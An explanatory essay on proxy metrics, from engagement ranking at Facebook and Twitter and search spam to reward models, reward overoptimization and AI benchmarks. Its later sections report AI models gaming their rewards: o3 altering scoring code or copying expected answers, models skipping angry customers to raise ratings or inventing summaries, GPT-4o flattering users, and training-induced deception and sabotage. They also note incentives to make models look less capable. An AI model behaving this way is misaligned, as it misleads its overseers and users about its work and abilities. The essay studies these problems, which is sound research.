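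The people who write posts also look for what gets high engagement. In 2019 Facebook found that administrators outside the United States, mainly in Kosovo and Macedonia, ran many of the most popular American pages and groups for Black, Christian and Native American users. They mainly copied posts that had already attracted high engagement, which takes much less effort than writing good ones. The model then learns from users' reactions to the posts it has chosen, so its predictions also affect the data it later learns from.

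### Facebook's "meaningful social interactions"

In January 2018 Mark Zuckerberg announced that Facebook would favour interaction between friends and family. He cited research suggesting that passively watching videos was worse for people's well-being than interacting with others, and said he expected people to spend less time on the site. *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021) used internal documents to report a second motive. Comments, likes and reshares had fallen during 2017, and the company feared that users might eventually leave.

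Facebook called its new measure "meaningful social interactions", or MSI. A like earned one point, an emoji reaction or a reshare without text earned five, and a substantial comment earned 30. Multipliers then adjusted the score for how closely the two people were connected. According to a CNN report carried by KEYT, Facebook based the weights on experiments in which it gave some posts a few more likes or comments, then used the results to predict how much more people would post. The weights therefore reflected what keeps people posting. The method did not measure well-being, and an angry comment could earn as many points as a kind one.

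The change did much of what the company wanted. In tests that August, the decline in comments slowed and the number of daily users mostly improved, while time spent on the site fell, as Zuckerberg had predicted. According to Cunningham and colleagues, Facebook surveyed 100,000 people and found no difference in well-being between users with the new ranking and a group it had kept on the old one for six months. Another test, however, found a 0.5 per cent increase in the number of people reporting the highest level of satisfaction.

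Such comparisons miss any harm that reaches both groups. If publishers respond to the new ranking with angrier posts, people on the old ranking see them too. There is some evidence that publishers did this. Jonah Peretti, the head of BuzzFeed, complained to Facebook that his staff felt pressure to make bad content. One of their successful posts, a list of things that "almost all white people" are guilty of saying, drew 16,000 comments, many from people arguing about race. A Polish party's social media team estimated that the change had raised the negative share of its posts from half to 80 per cent. Spanish parties told Facebook's researchers that they tried not to attack opponents harshly, but "you use what works".

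These witnesses had their own interests. BuzzFeed's traffic had dropped by 13 per cent, and a political party may want to blame an algorithm for its own nasty campaign. But Facebook's researchers heard similar complaints from Taiwan and India, and the company's data scientists thought the problem was real.

In 2019, Facebook's data scientists confirmed that posts with many angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation, toxicity and low-quality news, according to Machine Learning Times' *Five Points for Anger, One for a 'Like'*. Facebook later reduced the weight of the angry reaction, eventually to zero, and *How Facebook Fills the Feed* reports that the reduction limited the spread of such posts. This is better evidence than the 2019 correlation that the weight had helped them spread.

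Staff also proposed removing a bonus for posts likely to be reshared in long chains. Early tests on political and health posts reduced false content, and Facebook made the change for those topics in spring 2020. Zuckerberg was reluctant to extend it to other topics. According to a colleague's memo, he said, "We wouldn't launch if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact". Facebook had introduced MSI with the stated aim of improving well-being, but it could now reject a change meant to improve what people saw because the change lowered MSI.

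Facebook's spokesman replied that a ranking change was not the source of the world's divisions, some of which had been growing for decades before Facebook existed. This is true, but it does not answer the narrower charge that the formula rewarded divisive posts. Lars Backstrom, the vice president in charge of ranking, came closer to conceding that charge when he said that people will exploit any optimisation in some way and that Facebook had a team working to limit the damage. In 2021 the company began phasing out the use of predicted comments and shares to rank political posts higher.

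### What Twitter's algorithm selected

*Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) reports an outside test of Twitter's engagement algorithm that did not rely on leaked documents. In February 2023, 806 American adults installed a browser extension for the study. The researchers recruited them through an online work site and required them to use Twitter at least a few times a week and follow at least 50 accounts. The extension collected the first ten tweets that the algorithm would have shown each person, and the researchers simultaneously collected the ten newest tweets from accounts that person followed. Participants then rated all of these tweets in random order.

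The table shows how the engagement feed differed from the chronological one, in standard deviations. The researchers asked about opponents only for political tweets.

| | All tweets | Political tweets |
|---|---|---|
| Anger expressed by the author | +0.47 | +0.75 |
| Anger felt by the reader | +0.27 | +0.37 |
| Hostility to political opponents | – | +0.24 |
| Reader's opinion of their own opponents | – | −0.17 |
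| Reader wants to see tweets like this | +0.06 | −0.18 |

The chronological feed came from accounts participants had chosen, so their choice of angry accounts cannot fully explain the result. Participants also said they wanted the algorithm's political tweets less than the chronological ones, so a taste for angry politics can't easily explain it either. Engagement was therefore a misleading guide to the political tweets they wanted. It was a weak guide to what they wanted in general, since they only slightly preferred the algorithm's selection across all tweets, though that selection also made them feel a little happier.

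Milli and colleagues also re-ranked each person's tweets by whether the person wanted to see more like them, and kept the top ten. The resulting feed was happier, less angry and less partisan than the engagement feed. It was also less hostile, mainly because it had fewer attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side were about as common as in the engagement feed, and there were fewer tweets from political opponents. When the researchers broke ties in favour of tweets without hostility, they greatly reduced the hostility in the feed without showing people more from their own side. Users' stated preferences are therefore another proxy, and they can conflict with goals such as hearing from people who disagree.

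The re-ranking drew on only about twenty tweets per person, and the engagement algorithm had chosen half of them. The participants were younger and more Democratic than Twitter users as a whole. The study captured a single moment, so it could not show how authors would adapt to a different ranking.

Replies may be a large part of the reason X's algorithm promotes posts that conflict with users' values. Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm*, asked 715 American users about their values, such as tradition or caring for others, and compared the answers with the values expressed in posts. Users' values had an average correlation of 0.30 with those in posts from accounts they followed, but −0.15 with those in posts the algorithm promoted. People's likes and reposts matched their values fairly well, with correlations between 0.22 and 0.41. The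 correlation for replies was −0.07 among Democrats and 0.06 among Republicans, probably because people often reply to argue.

Under the weights Twitter published in 2023, a predicted reply counted up to 27 times as much as a predicted like. If people reply to posts they object to, an algorithm that learns from replies could show them more of those posts. The data on users' own behaviour came from only 149 people, and few of their actions were replies, so Epstein and colleagues say this explanation still needs testing.

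By August 2026, a predicted reply on X counted only ten times as much as a like. Later that year, the company added labels for posts that push people to reply. Peter Mick, a user who reads each release of the code, reports in *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE* that a labelled post is supposed to get no points for predicted replies, though he could not confirm that the rule was already in force.

### Does engagement track real value?

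Platforms defend engagement ranking by arguing that people use the product more and come back more often. In 2020 Facebook and Instagram gave some users a mostly chronological feed, and over three months the time those users spent fell by 20 per cent on Facebook and 10 per cent on Instagram. A group that Twitter kept on a chronological feed saw about 38 per cent fewer tweets a day. People are free to leave, so their return is some evidence that they get something they value.

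Chronological feeds do not always show less untrustworthy content. On Facebook, the share of views that went to untrustworthy sources was 70 per cent higher in the chronological feed than in the ranked one. But the ranked feeds in these tests also included penalties for low-quality posts, which Cunningham and colleagues consider important, so the difference is not due to engagement ranking alone.

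*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) reports an independent experiment in which 4,965 people used a randomly assigned feed for about seven weeks in 2023. Among those who had been using the chronological feed, switching to the algorithm raised engagement by 0.14 standard deviations and made their political opinions more conservative. The switch had no significant effect on well-being or on hostility between supporters of the two parties. These null results are weak evidence against engagement as a target, because even large ranking changes rarely move broad measures like these by more than 0.05 standard deviations.

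Engagement is easier to distinguish from value to users in longer tests. Facebook removed several quality penalties, including one for clickbait, for a random group of users. After a month these users were more active than others, with about 0.4 per cent more post views, but after two years they were less active. When YouTube demoted tabloid-style videos, watch time was down by 0.5 per cent after three weeks, but within three months it had risen above that of the comparison group.

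Platforms usually test a change for only a week or two before deciding whether to launch it. Based on tests that short, both companies would have chosen the ranking that later reduced activity on their platforms, so short-term engagement was a poor proxy even for the companies' own goals.

Retention is an imperfect measure of value to users, since someone may open an app every day and wish they didn't. Platforms can measure value more directly by asking a random sample of users whether a particular post was worth their time. People who write posts cannot easily flood such a survey, because the platform decides whom to ask. In a 15-day test, Facebook added predicted survey answers to its ranking of political posts, and views of misinformation fell by 12 per cent. The predictions are crude, however. One platform reported a correlation of only about 0.2 between predicted and actual answers.

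Showing less of what drives engagement need not make a feed less enjoyable. Northwestern University (2026) describes an experiment in which a feed demoted toxic posts and people who post constantly. Users saw less toxic content and enjoyed the platform about as much. Companies that train chatbots on users' approval also have to ask whether users' immediate reactions reflect what they value.

### Links and mass-produced pages

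A publisher who wants comments must provoke readers into writing them, but a website owner who wants links can simply make them. Google's founders, Sergey Brin and Larry Page, built their search engine in the late 1990s around PageRank, which treats a link as a recommendation. At the time people mostly linked to pages they found useful, so links were a good sign of quality. In a common version of the formula, a page's score is

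0.15 + 0.85 × (the sum, over all pages that link to it, of each page's score divided by its number of links),

and the average page scores about 1. Suppose a shop creates 1,000 empty pages, each with a single link to its home page. Nobody links to the empty pages, so each scores 0.15 and passes on 0.85 × 0.15 = 0.1275. Together they add 127.5 to the home page's score, over a hundred times what an average page has in total.

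Google learned to discount link farms. It also added other signals and paid people to act as raters. Sellers of links responded by placing them on real websites. Links remained informative enough for Facebook to use a PageRank-type score when it ranked posts from websites. But this gives sites more reason to fake links, because links can bring them traffic from Facebook as well as from search.

Until a few years ago, spammers had to copy their pages from elsewhere or pay someone to write them. Language models have made original text almost free. In the earlier model of a college that can raise its score by improving or by gaming, the share of a rise that reflects real improvement falls from half to 9 per cent when gaming becomes ten times cheaper.

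Search results had problems even before such pages became common. Janek Bevendorff and colleagues followed thousands of product-review searches for a year and reported in 2024 that higher-ranked pages tended to have more affiliate links, which pay the site for sales, and showed signs of poorer writing. Google's anti-spam measures helped only temporarily. That year Google also banned mass-producing pages mainly to rank in search, whether people or machines write them.

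The marketing firm Graphite estimated in 2025 that AI wrote about half of new English-language articles on the web, but only about 14 per cent of the articles in Google's results. These figures suggest that most mass-produced pages failed to rank, but they do not measure spam, because detection software makes mistakes and AI articles can be useful. Social platforms also have a problem with mass-produced posts. Mick found that by late 2026 X's code could automatically give replies a 30-day label for "llm slop", meaning worthless text from a language model.

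## Rewards used to train AI models

Social media platforms use scores to choose among posts that people have written, but AI companies also use them to change the system that does the writing. They score answers written by a language model, then adjust the model to write more like the high-scoring ones. They want correct and useful answers, but they can train only on a proxy, such as whether people prefer an answer or whether a program passes its tests.

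### Training on people's choices

A language model first learns to predict the next word across a huge collection of text. Developers then usually train it on examples of good answers. After that, many use a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback, which has three steps:

1. The model writes several answers to the same prompt, and people compare them in pairs and pick the better one.
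2. Developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict these choices. It takes in a prompt and an answer and outputs a single number.
3. The language model writes answers to new prompts, and the reward model scores them. A training algorithm then makes high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring ones less likely.

The third step repeats over far more answers than people could read, which is why developers need a reward model at all. The usual formula turns the scores of two answers, a and b, into the chance that people prefer the first:

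1 / (1 + e^−(a − b))

If two answers have equal scores, the chance that a person prefers the first is 50 per cent. If the first is one point ahead, the chance is 73 per cent, and at three points it is 95 per cent. Developers adjust the reward model until these chances fit people's choices as well as possible. The model learns from a limited number of comparisons, so it will score some answers wrongly, especially ones unlike any that people compared.

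Developers can also use a reward model without changing the language model. In best-of-n sampling, the language model writes n answers to a prompt and the user sees only the one with the highest score.

### Training on automatic checks

A simple program can score a model's work on some tasks. It can compare the answer to a maths problem with the known solution, or run tests on a piece of software. Companies rely heavily on such checks to train reasoning models, which write out their working at length before they answer.

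Flattery doesn't affect an automatic check, but the check is still only a proxy for what the developer wants. Suppose a developer trains a model to write a sorting program and tests the program on five lists. A program that just stores the five correct results will pass every test but fail on other lists. The model gets the same reward for writing it as for writing a program that can sort any list.

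### One optimiser and thousands of attempts

Colleges compete with hundreds of rivals for places in a ranking, so much of their effort cancels out. In AI training, the training algorithm is the only optimiser, so all the optimisation pressure goes into raising the score.

A developer can also search for high scores much more widely than a college president, who can try a handful of ways to gain points in a year. The developer can have a model write thousands of answers to one prompt and keep the one that scores highest. As with picking the top college out of a thousand, part of the highest score is probably due to error.

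A model can learn to game its reward without anyone intending it. At Clemson, someone had to think of asking graduates for $5, but a training algorithm reinforces whatever answers score well, including those that score well because of a flaw in the reward model. If a few answers happen to flatter the user and score higher for it, training makes flattery more common.

Developers have two advantages over the editors of a college ranking. They can control the optimisation pressure by stopping training whenever they like, and they can test the model in other ways before the public uses it.

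### Measuring where the goal starts to fall

Researchers had often seen models get worse when trained too hard against a reward model, but measuring the effect was expensive because it required many human judgements. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton replaced the human judges with a large "gold" reward model, which had 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a neural network) and compared pairs of answers. They trained smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on about 90,000 of its choices. They then optimised a language model against one of these smaller models and used the gold model to check whether its answers had really improved.

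They used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence to measure how far the language model had moved from its starting point. It is the average natural logarithm of the ratio between the new model's probability of giving an answer and the original model's, taken over answers the new model writes. If the new model writes only half of the answers the original writes, each twice as often, the KL divergence is log 2, or about 0.69. For best-of-n sampling it is log n − (n − 1)/n, so it grows slowly as n rises.

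Let d be the square root of the KL divergence. The gold score R, measured from the original model's average, closely followed

R = d(α − βd)

for best-of-n sampling and

R = d(α − β log d)

for reinforcement learning. In both formulas, α mainly sets how fast the true reward rises at first, and β sets how soon errors in the proxy drag it down. The constants differ between the two methods.

The first curve peaks where its slope, α − 2βd, equals zero, which gives d = α/(2β). With invented values of 1 for α and 0.2 for β, the peak is at d = 2.5, where the true reward is 1.25. The table shows how many answers a developer would have to generate to reach that peak.

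| Answers to choose from | d | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.18 | 0.90 |
| 100 | 1.90 | 1.18 |
| 1,400 | 2.50 | 1.25 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 1.16 |
| 1 million | 3.58 | 1.02 |
| 1 billion | 4.44 | 0.50 |

Most of the gain comes from the first ten answers. The decline is slow in this example, and choosing among a million answers would still give a better result than taking the first. But the proxy score keeps rising throughout the table.

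For reinforcement learning, the gold score peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1). This method moved the model much further from its starting point than best-of-n sampling did for the same gain, and its gold score peaked somewhat higher. KL divergence is therefore a poor way to compare optimisation pressure between the two methods, though it works well within either one.

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data for up to 1,000 answers, then generated 60,000 and found that it still held. This bears on Maier and colleagues' argument that nobody can tell in advance where optimisation becomes harmful. In this experiment, the curve could be extended well beyond the data, but only because the gold model had already supplied true scores for the early part. A company that trains on human preferences would first have to pay people to judge enough optimised answers to fit the curve.

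Larger reward models had a smaller β, so one could safely optimise harder against them. Training reward models on more comparisons also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000, reward models of every size were little better than chance. The size of the language model mattered less than one might expect. A model with 6 billion parameters gained less from training than one with 1.2 billion, because it started out better, but both peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

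Gao and colleagues think the true reward falls mostly because the reward model has to score answers unlike those it learned from. If longer answers were always better in its training data, for example, it may give high scores to answers that are far too long. Independent, normally distributed errors in its scores could not make the true reward fall on their own.

The experiment's main limitation is its gold model, which stands in for people but does not make their mistakes, such as preferring an answer that only looks right. The experiment measured the gap between a reward model and the gold model it imitates, but not the gap between the gold model and what people actually want.

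### What later experiments found

Some newer methods train the language model directly on people's choices, without the separate reward model that Gao and colleagues studied. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found the same rise and fall with these methods. It used the share of comparisons a model won, as judged by GPT-4, as a stand-in for true reward. The reinforcement learning formula fitted these results well, with half the typical error of a quadratic curve. Correcting for the length of answers did not solve the problem and may have made it worse.

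Gao and colleagues could not find a clean rule for how the results depend on the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, proposed one. If M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence that training allows, the best achievable gain grows roughly as

√(the smaller of log M and K).

While K is smaller than log M, the gain rises with √K, which Gao and colleagues call d. Once K passes log M, the comparisons contain too little information to support further gains. Ten times as much data adds only about 2.3 to log M, so it justifies only a little more optimisation.

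Aouad and colleagues proved limits of this form for a simplified case in which the values of answers are normally distributed. They then tested the effect of M with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion. They trained the reward models on 600 to 300,000 comparisons and chose among up to 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts. The square root of log M explained 97 to 99 per cent of the variation in peak reward when they added no noise to the gold model's choices, and around 95 per cent when they added noise that reversed about a third of the choices.

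The experiment clearly shows that returns to data diminish, but it supports the exact formula less strongly. For the smallest reward model, log M fitted almost as well as its square root. If the gain is strictly proportional to the square root of log M, increasing the number of comparisons from 600 to 300,000 raises the gain by only about 40 per cent. The experiment also used a gold model in place of people, as Gao and colleagues had done. Aouad and colleagues leave a test with human preferences to future work.

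### The penalty for moving too far

To keep a model near the answers its reward model can judge, developers often subtract a penalty from the score. The training algorithm then maximises

average score − c × KL divergence,

where c sets the strength of the penalty. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the penalty worked like stopping the training early. It held the model closer to its start, but at any given distance the true reward was no higher than without a penalty. They warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

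Kwa and colleagues showed that the penalty can fail completely if the reward model's errors have a heavy tail. In an invented example, one in every million answers from the original model contains some odd text that the reward model mistakenly scores at a million points. Training raises the frequency of such answers to one in a thousand, which raises the average score by about 1,000 points. The KL divergence is only about 0.006, because the other 999 answers in every thousand are unchanged in content and quality. If scores instead followed a normal distribution, a one-in-a-million answer would be less than five standard deviations above the average, so making such answers a thousand times more common would add only about 0.005 standard deviations to the average score.

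One theorem shows that with any heavy-tailed score, a model can reach an arbitrarily high average while its KL divergence stays arbitrarily close to zero. When errors are light-tailed and independent of true value, a KL penalty works, and true value can rise without limit as developers relax it. The first result shows only that bad solutions exist, and training may not find them. Developers can also rule them out by capping the score, but a cap causes problems when extreme values are real. Capping a trading program's rewards, for instance, would remove its incentive to avoid a ruinous loss.

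Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters, to see which case applies in practice. The models' scores looked mostly light-tailed. A search for text with extremely high scores found nothing useful to a model trying to game the reward. Using the highest-scoring text it found in 1 per cent of answers would have raised the average score by less than 0.03, at a KL divergence of about 13. Best-of-n sampling could choose from more than a million answers at the same divergence.

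Light tails and independent errors should prevent the decline that Gao and colleagues measured. The most likely explanation for the decline is that the errors are not independent. Features that wrongly raise a reward model's score, such as padding, may also make an answer worse. Kwa and colleagues conclude that the penalty alone cannot explain why training on human feedback has worked as well as it has.

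Collecting fresh comparisons during training might help more. A developer can pause training, have people compare the model's latest answers, train a new reward model on their choices and then resume. If training covers the same total distance in k equal rounds, Gao and colleagues' formula implies an extra true reward of βd log k. With α = 1, β = 0.3 and d = 4, four rounds instead of one would raise the true reward from 2.3 to 4. They derived this by assuming the constants stay the same in every round and the distances add up, but did not test it.

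### Flattery in GPT-4o

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT. The updated model flattered users, agreed with them too readily, and encouraged anger and impulsive decisions. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. OpenAI finished the release on 25 April and began withdrawing the update three days later.

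OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company trains its models on several reward signals, each with its own weight. The update it discusses added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

A small change in weights can reverse what training rewards. Suppose a user asks about a bad business plan. An honest answer scores 8 on the main signal and 4 on predicted user ratings, while a flattering one scores 6 and 9. If predicted ratings make up 10 per cent of the reward, the honest answer scores higher overall, 7.6 to 6.3. At 30 per cent, the flattering answer scores higher, 6.9 to 6.8, and training then makes flattery more common.

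The update did well on OpenAI's standard tests before release, and users in a small trial seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers said that its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for flattery and went ahead because of the users' response. The trial was poor evidence of whether the model flattered users, because it relied partly on the same kind of approval that the model had been trained to win. A model that had learned to flatter would probably pass it. OpenAI later called the decision a mistake and said it would add tests for flattery.

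We cannot tell from OpenAI's account how much the thumbs-up signal contributed, because the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial when tested separately. But an error toward flattery was predictable, since users often like to hear that they are right. OpenAI had discussed this risk in GPT-4o before the release.

### Qualities the score leaves out

GPT-4o's flattery fits Holmstrom and Milgrom's argument that rewarding one part of a job draws effort away from the rest. Wang and Huang (2026) applied that argument to AI training in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*. They assume that good work has several qualities, that the score covers only some of them, that effort is limited, and that training has some effect on how a model divides its effort. They prove that the model will then put less effort than is ideal into the qualities the score leaves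 out.

Suppose a model has 100 units of effort to divide between giving correct facts, which the score measures, and admitting uncertainty, which it doesn't. The quality of each is the square root of the effort spent on it, and both count equally towards the total value. The best split is 50–50, which gives a total of about 14.1. In Wang and Huang's model, a share λ of the behaviour follows the score and the rest follows what the developers want. The table assumes that the score gives correct facts their proper weight.

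| λ | Effort on facts | Effort on admitting uncertainty | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 50 | 14.1 |
| 0.5 | 80 | 20 | 13.4 |
| 0.8 | 96 | 4 | 11.8 |

The theorem compares the trained model with an ideal one, not with the same model before training. A model with more effort available may improve even on qualities that nobody scores. The shortfall from the ideal is also smaller if the qualities go together, as when careful reasoning makes an answer both more accurate and clearer. It can be avoided if the score covers everything that matters, which Wang and Huang consider possible in formal verification but unrealistic for general tasks.

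Their second result concerns agents, which are models that use tools such as a web browser or a database to carry out a task. A model can go wrong when it combines any two tools, and the number of pairs rises from 45 with ten tools to 4,950 with 100. If developers' spending on checks grows more slowly than the square of the number of tools, the share of qualities they check falls toward zero.

Wang and Huang reject the objection that a single check of the final result covers all the combinations at once. They argue that a single score is only one dimension, so it leaves nearly everything uncontrolled. This isn't convincing, because in their own model a single number that added up all the qualities with the right weights would lead to the ideal split. How hard it is to find such a number depends more on the task than on how many tools the model has. They also conjecture that sufficiently capable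 models might put effort into making their work harder to evaluate.

### Passing the test without doing the task

When an AI system earns a high score without doing the intended task, researchers call it reward hacking. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, describes many cases from software and AI research tasks in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025). The clearest examples came from o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, which sometimes altered the scoring code or copied the answer the code checked against.

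METR found reward hacking in 0.7 per cent of o3's runs on one broad set of tasks, though it may have missed some. The rate was more than 43 times higher on a set of AI research tasks, and on one of these o3 hacked in every run. This was possibly because o3 could read the whole scoring program in the research tasks, which made the program easier to get around. The research tasks were probably also harder, and METR ran them with different supporting software.

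METR gave o3 no reward for its scores in these tests. The behaviour probably came from training, where similar tricks would have earned rewards. Misunderstanding the task does not always explain it. After o3 had planned one of the hacks, METR asked it ten times whether the plan followed the user's intention, and it answered no every time.

Telling o3 not to cheat hardly helped. METR tried four different additions to the instructions for one task, with 20 runs each, and o3 still planned to hack in most runs. It did so in 14 of 20 runs even when the instructions presented the task as research with real consequences. In a one-week project for BlueDot, which runs AI safety training, a participant found hacking in all ten runs of a similar test. Clearer instructions made no difference, but a warning that cheating would lead to disqualification cut the number to three in ten. This only weakly suggests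 that the wording matters, because there were so few runs and an AI model judged them.

People who tried METR's tasks earned more for higher scores, yet METR knew of only one who had hacked in the same way. The comparison is not entirely fair, because people had easier ways to cheat, such as starting the clock late, and a few did.

*Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026), a broader study, suggests that training on automatic checks is part of the cause. It uses eight test settings, most of which involve no programming. In one, the model works in customer service and must send each customer a link for rating the conversation. It can raise its average rating by not sending the link to angry customers, much as a surgeon can improve a published death rate by turning away frail patients. In another, the model must summarise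 several articles, but one is missing, and a loose automatic check will accept an invented summary of it.

Every leading model in the study gamed the score at least sometimes in most of the settings. Most of these models date from 2025. Grok 4, from Elon Musk's company xAI, had the highest average rate of gaming, and two of Anthropic's Claude models had the lowest.

To isolate the effect of training, Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues compared four pairs of open models. In each pair, the second model was the first after further reinforcement learning, largely on maths and programming problems with automatic checks. Gaming was between 32 and 170 per cent more common in the second model of each pair. On average, the rate quadrupled in the programming settings, which most resemble the training, and rose by 43 per cent in the others.

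Greater ability explains some of this increase, because the earlier models sometimes could not get far enough in a task to game it. In the pair with the smallest increase, the first model had already learned from the written reasoning of other reasoning models, so that comparison probably understates the effect. Giving a model more room to reason before it answered also raised the average rate of gaming in all six models tested this way, though only slightly in some. Explicitly telling models not to exploit the flaw, or allowing them to give up, reduced gaming substantially but did not end it.

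METR considers the cheating it saw fairly harmless in itself, because a program that merely fools its tests usually fails in obvious ways when someone tries to use it. The cheating would matter more if models that learned to game tests also began to misbehave elsewhere. A November 2025 study by MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic found that rewarding certain hacks in training could lead to other harmful behaviour, including deception and sabotage.

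## Scores used to compare AI models and to limit them

After training a model, developers use another set of scores to persuade customers that it is better than its rivals. They have the same incentive as colleges to raise those scores without improving anything else. In late 2026 OpenAI proposed using a score to limit how capable AI models may become. Developers would then gain by making a model look less capable than it is.

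### How a test score is made

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a rule for marking the answers. MMLU, one of the best known, consists of multiple-choice questions on academic subjects. GPT-3 scored 43.9 per cent on it in 2020 and GPT-4.1 scored 90.2 per cent in 2025, according to the newsletter Understanding AI. About 6.5 per cent of the questions contain errors, so a model can hardly score above 93 per cent without cheating. AI companies have since stopped reporting MMLU scores.

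A score also depends on how the developer runs the test. *Understanding AI Benchmarks* lists the main choices, including how long the model may reason, which tools it can use and how many attempts it gets. Suppose a model has a 40 per cent chance of solving each problem on any one try. It scores 40 per cent with one attempt, about 92 per cent if it needs at least one success in five attempts, and about 1 per cent if it must succeed on all five. A developer that tries several set-ups and reports the highest score does what Clemson did with its financial definitions.

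### Test questions in the training data

Language models learn from web text that includes many benchmark questions and their answers. Researchers call this contamination, and it can happen without anyone intending it. Suppose a model has memorised the answers to a fifth of a test's questions and can solve 60 per cent of the rest. It scores 20 + 0.6 × 80 = 68 per cent, which beats a more capable model that can solve 65 per cent of the test and has memorised nothing.

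SWE-bench Verified measures how well models fix real faults in open-source software by running each project's own tests on the result. The best models scored near 80 per cent, but OpenAI stopped reporting scores on it in February 2026, for reasons that Landgrebe and Smith (2026) summarise in *Why machines will still not rule the world*. OpenAI had audited 138 problems that a strong model failed to solve consistently, and found serious flaws in 59.4 per cent of them, including tests that rejected correct solutions. Leading models could also reproduce some of the official solutions from memory.

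Each of these faults makes the other worse. If a test accepts only something close to the official solution, a model that remembers it passes, while a model that works out a different correct fix fails. Near the top of the scale, the benchmark may therefore reward memory more than skill. (The audit covered only hard problems, so the share of flawed problems in the whole benchmark is probably lower.)

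SWE-bench Pro, a newer test, uses private code to limit contamination. Leading models scored about 23 per cent when it came out, while comparable models scored above 70 per cent on the older test. Some of that gap exists because the new test's tasks are longer and harder. Landgrebe and Smith also cite a review of 55 studies that found no consistently reliable way to detect contamination, so outsiders can rarely rule it out.

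### A leaderboard built on votes

Chatbot Arena, which opened in 2023, has no fixed set of questions for models to memorise. A user types any prompt, two anonymous models answer, and the user votes for the better answer. The leaderboard converts these votes into scores using essentially the same formula that developers use to fit reward models to people's choices. Under this formula, beating a strong model counts for more than beating a weak one. A model that scores 100 points more than another should win about 64 per cent of their contests.

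*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined 2 million of these contests, covering 243 models. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, whose own models compete on the leaderboard. The paper found that some developers could test many variants privately and publish only the best score. Meta tested 27 private variants in the month before it released Llama 4 in April 2025. Google tested 10 between January and March, and academic laboratories tested none.

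Publishing the best of many noisy scores exaggerates a model's quality. To see how much chance matters, Singh and colleagues entered the same Cohere model twice under different names. One copy scored 1052 and the other 1069, with four other developers' models between them. Each score's margin of error was about 20 points. If this is the usual 95 per cent margin, the best of 27 identical copies would score about 20 points too high on average.

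The gain is larger when the variants really differ. Two versions of a bigger Cohere model scored 1059 and 1097. Singh and colleagues also simulated the practice, but they report a gain of about 100 points from 10 variants in one place and about 50 points from 20 in another, so its size is uncertain. Part of the gain is genuine, because the developer has found the variant that voters like best. But a company with a weaker set of models can still overtake a rival that enters only one model.

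The leaderboard's operators denied treating anyone unfairly. They said they tried to honour every request for testing and that some developers asked for more tests than others. This defence works against the charge of favouritism only if every developer knew it could ask. The statistical bias remains, because it is the same whoever gets to choose which model to publish, though fresh votes on the published model would gradually correct a lucky score.

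Developers can also tune a model to the questions and tastes of the people who vote. Companies with many models on the leaderboard see more of its prompts, and OpenAI and Google each received about a fifth of all the data. Those prompts help predict later ones, since 7.3 per cent of the prompts from December 2024 reappeared word for word in January. Singh and colleagues trained three versions of a small model with different shares of Arena data and compared each with one of Meta's models. They used GPT-4o to judge the answers to 500 difficult Arena prompts.

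| Share of Arena data in training | Win rate on Arena prompts | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate more than doubled while MMLU scores fell slightly, so a developer can greatly improve a model's results on Arena-style prompts without improving the model at everything. These results are weaker evidence that the model didn't really get better, because MMLU mostly tests knowledge, and a model could become better at answering ordinary requests without knowing more.

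Meta advertised a score that put its Llama 4 Maverick model second on a leaderboard ranked by votes, but the voters had judged an experimental version tuned for conversation, not the version Meta released. The released version later ranked around 30th. Voters did prefer the experimental version, so the votes measured their preferences correctly, but the advertised rank was misleading because customers could not get that version.

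### What the scores still predict

Some newer tests are meant to be closer to real work. METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is how long people need for tasks that the model can complete half the time. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, objects that computers mark all the tasks, that none involve other autonomous agents, and that mistakes carry a penalty in few of them. METR acknowledges these differences from ordinary work. The estimates have also become imprecise. In April 2026, Understanding AI reported that one ranged from 5 to 66 hours.

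A model can also become more capable without becoming more useful to a particular person. In *AI #197*, the blogger thezvi found GPT-6.2 Astra intelligent but in many ways less useful than before, and kept working mostly with Claude Opus 5.5. Someone who does different work might disagree.

Better evidence comes from comparing a test with the same behaviour in real use. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes such a comparison of how often models respect warnings. Models that often reasoned about being tested respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests, so the tests overstated how often they misbehaved. But models with better test scores still tended to behave better in real use. This comparison concerned safety, and a similar one for usefulness would need to compare benchmark scores with the quality of finished work.

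### The perplexity proposal

Companies also use benchmarks to argue that a model is too weak to be dangerous. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* points out that their safety policies rely partly on these upper limits on a model's abilities. A test that nearly every new model passes can no longer establish such a limit.

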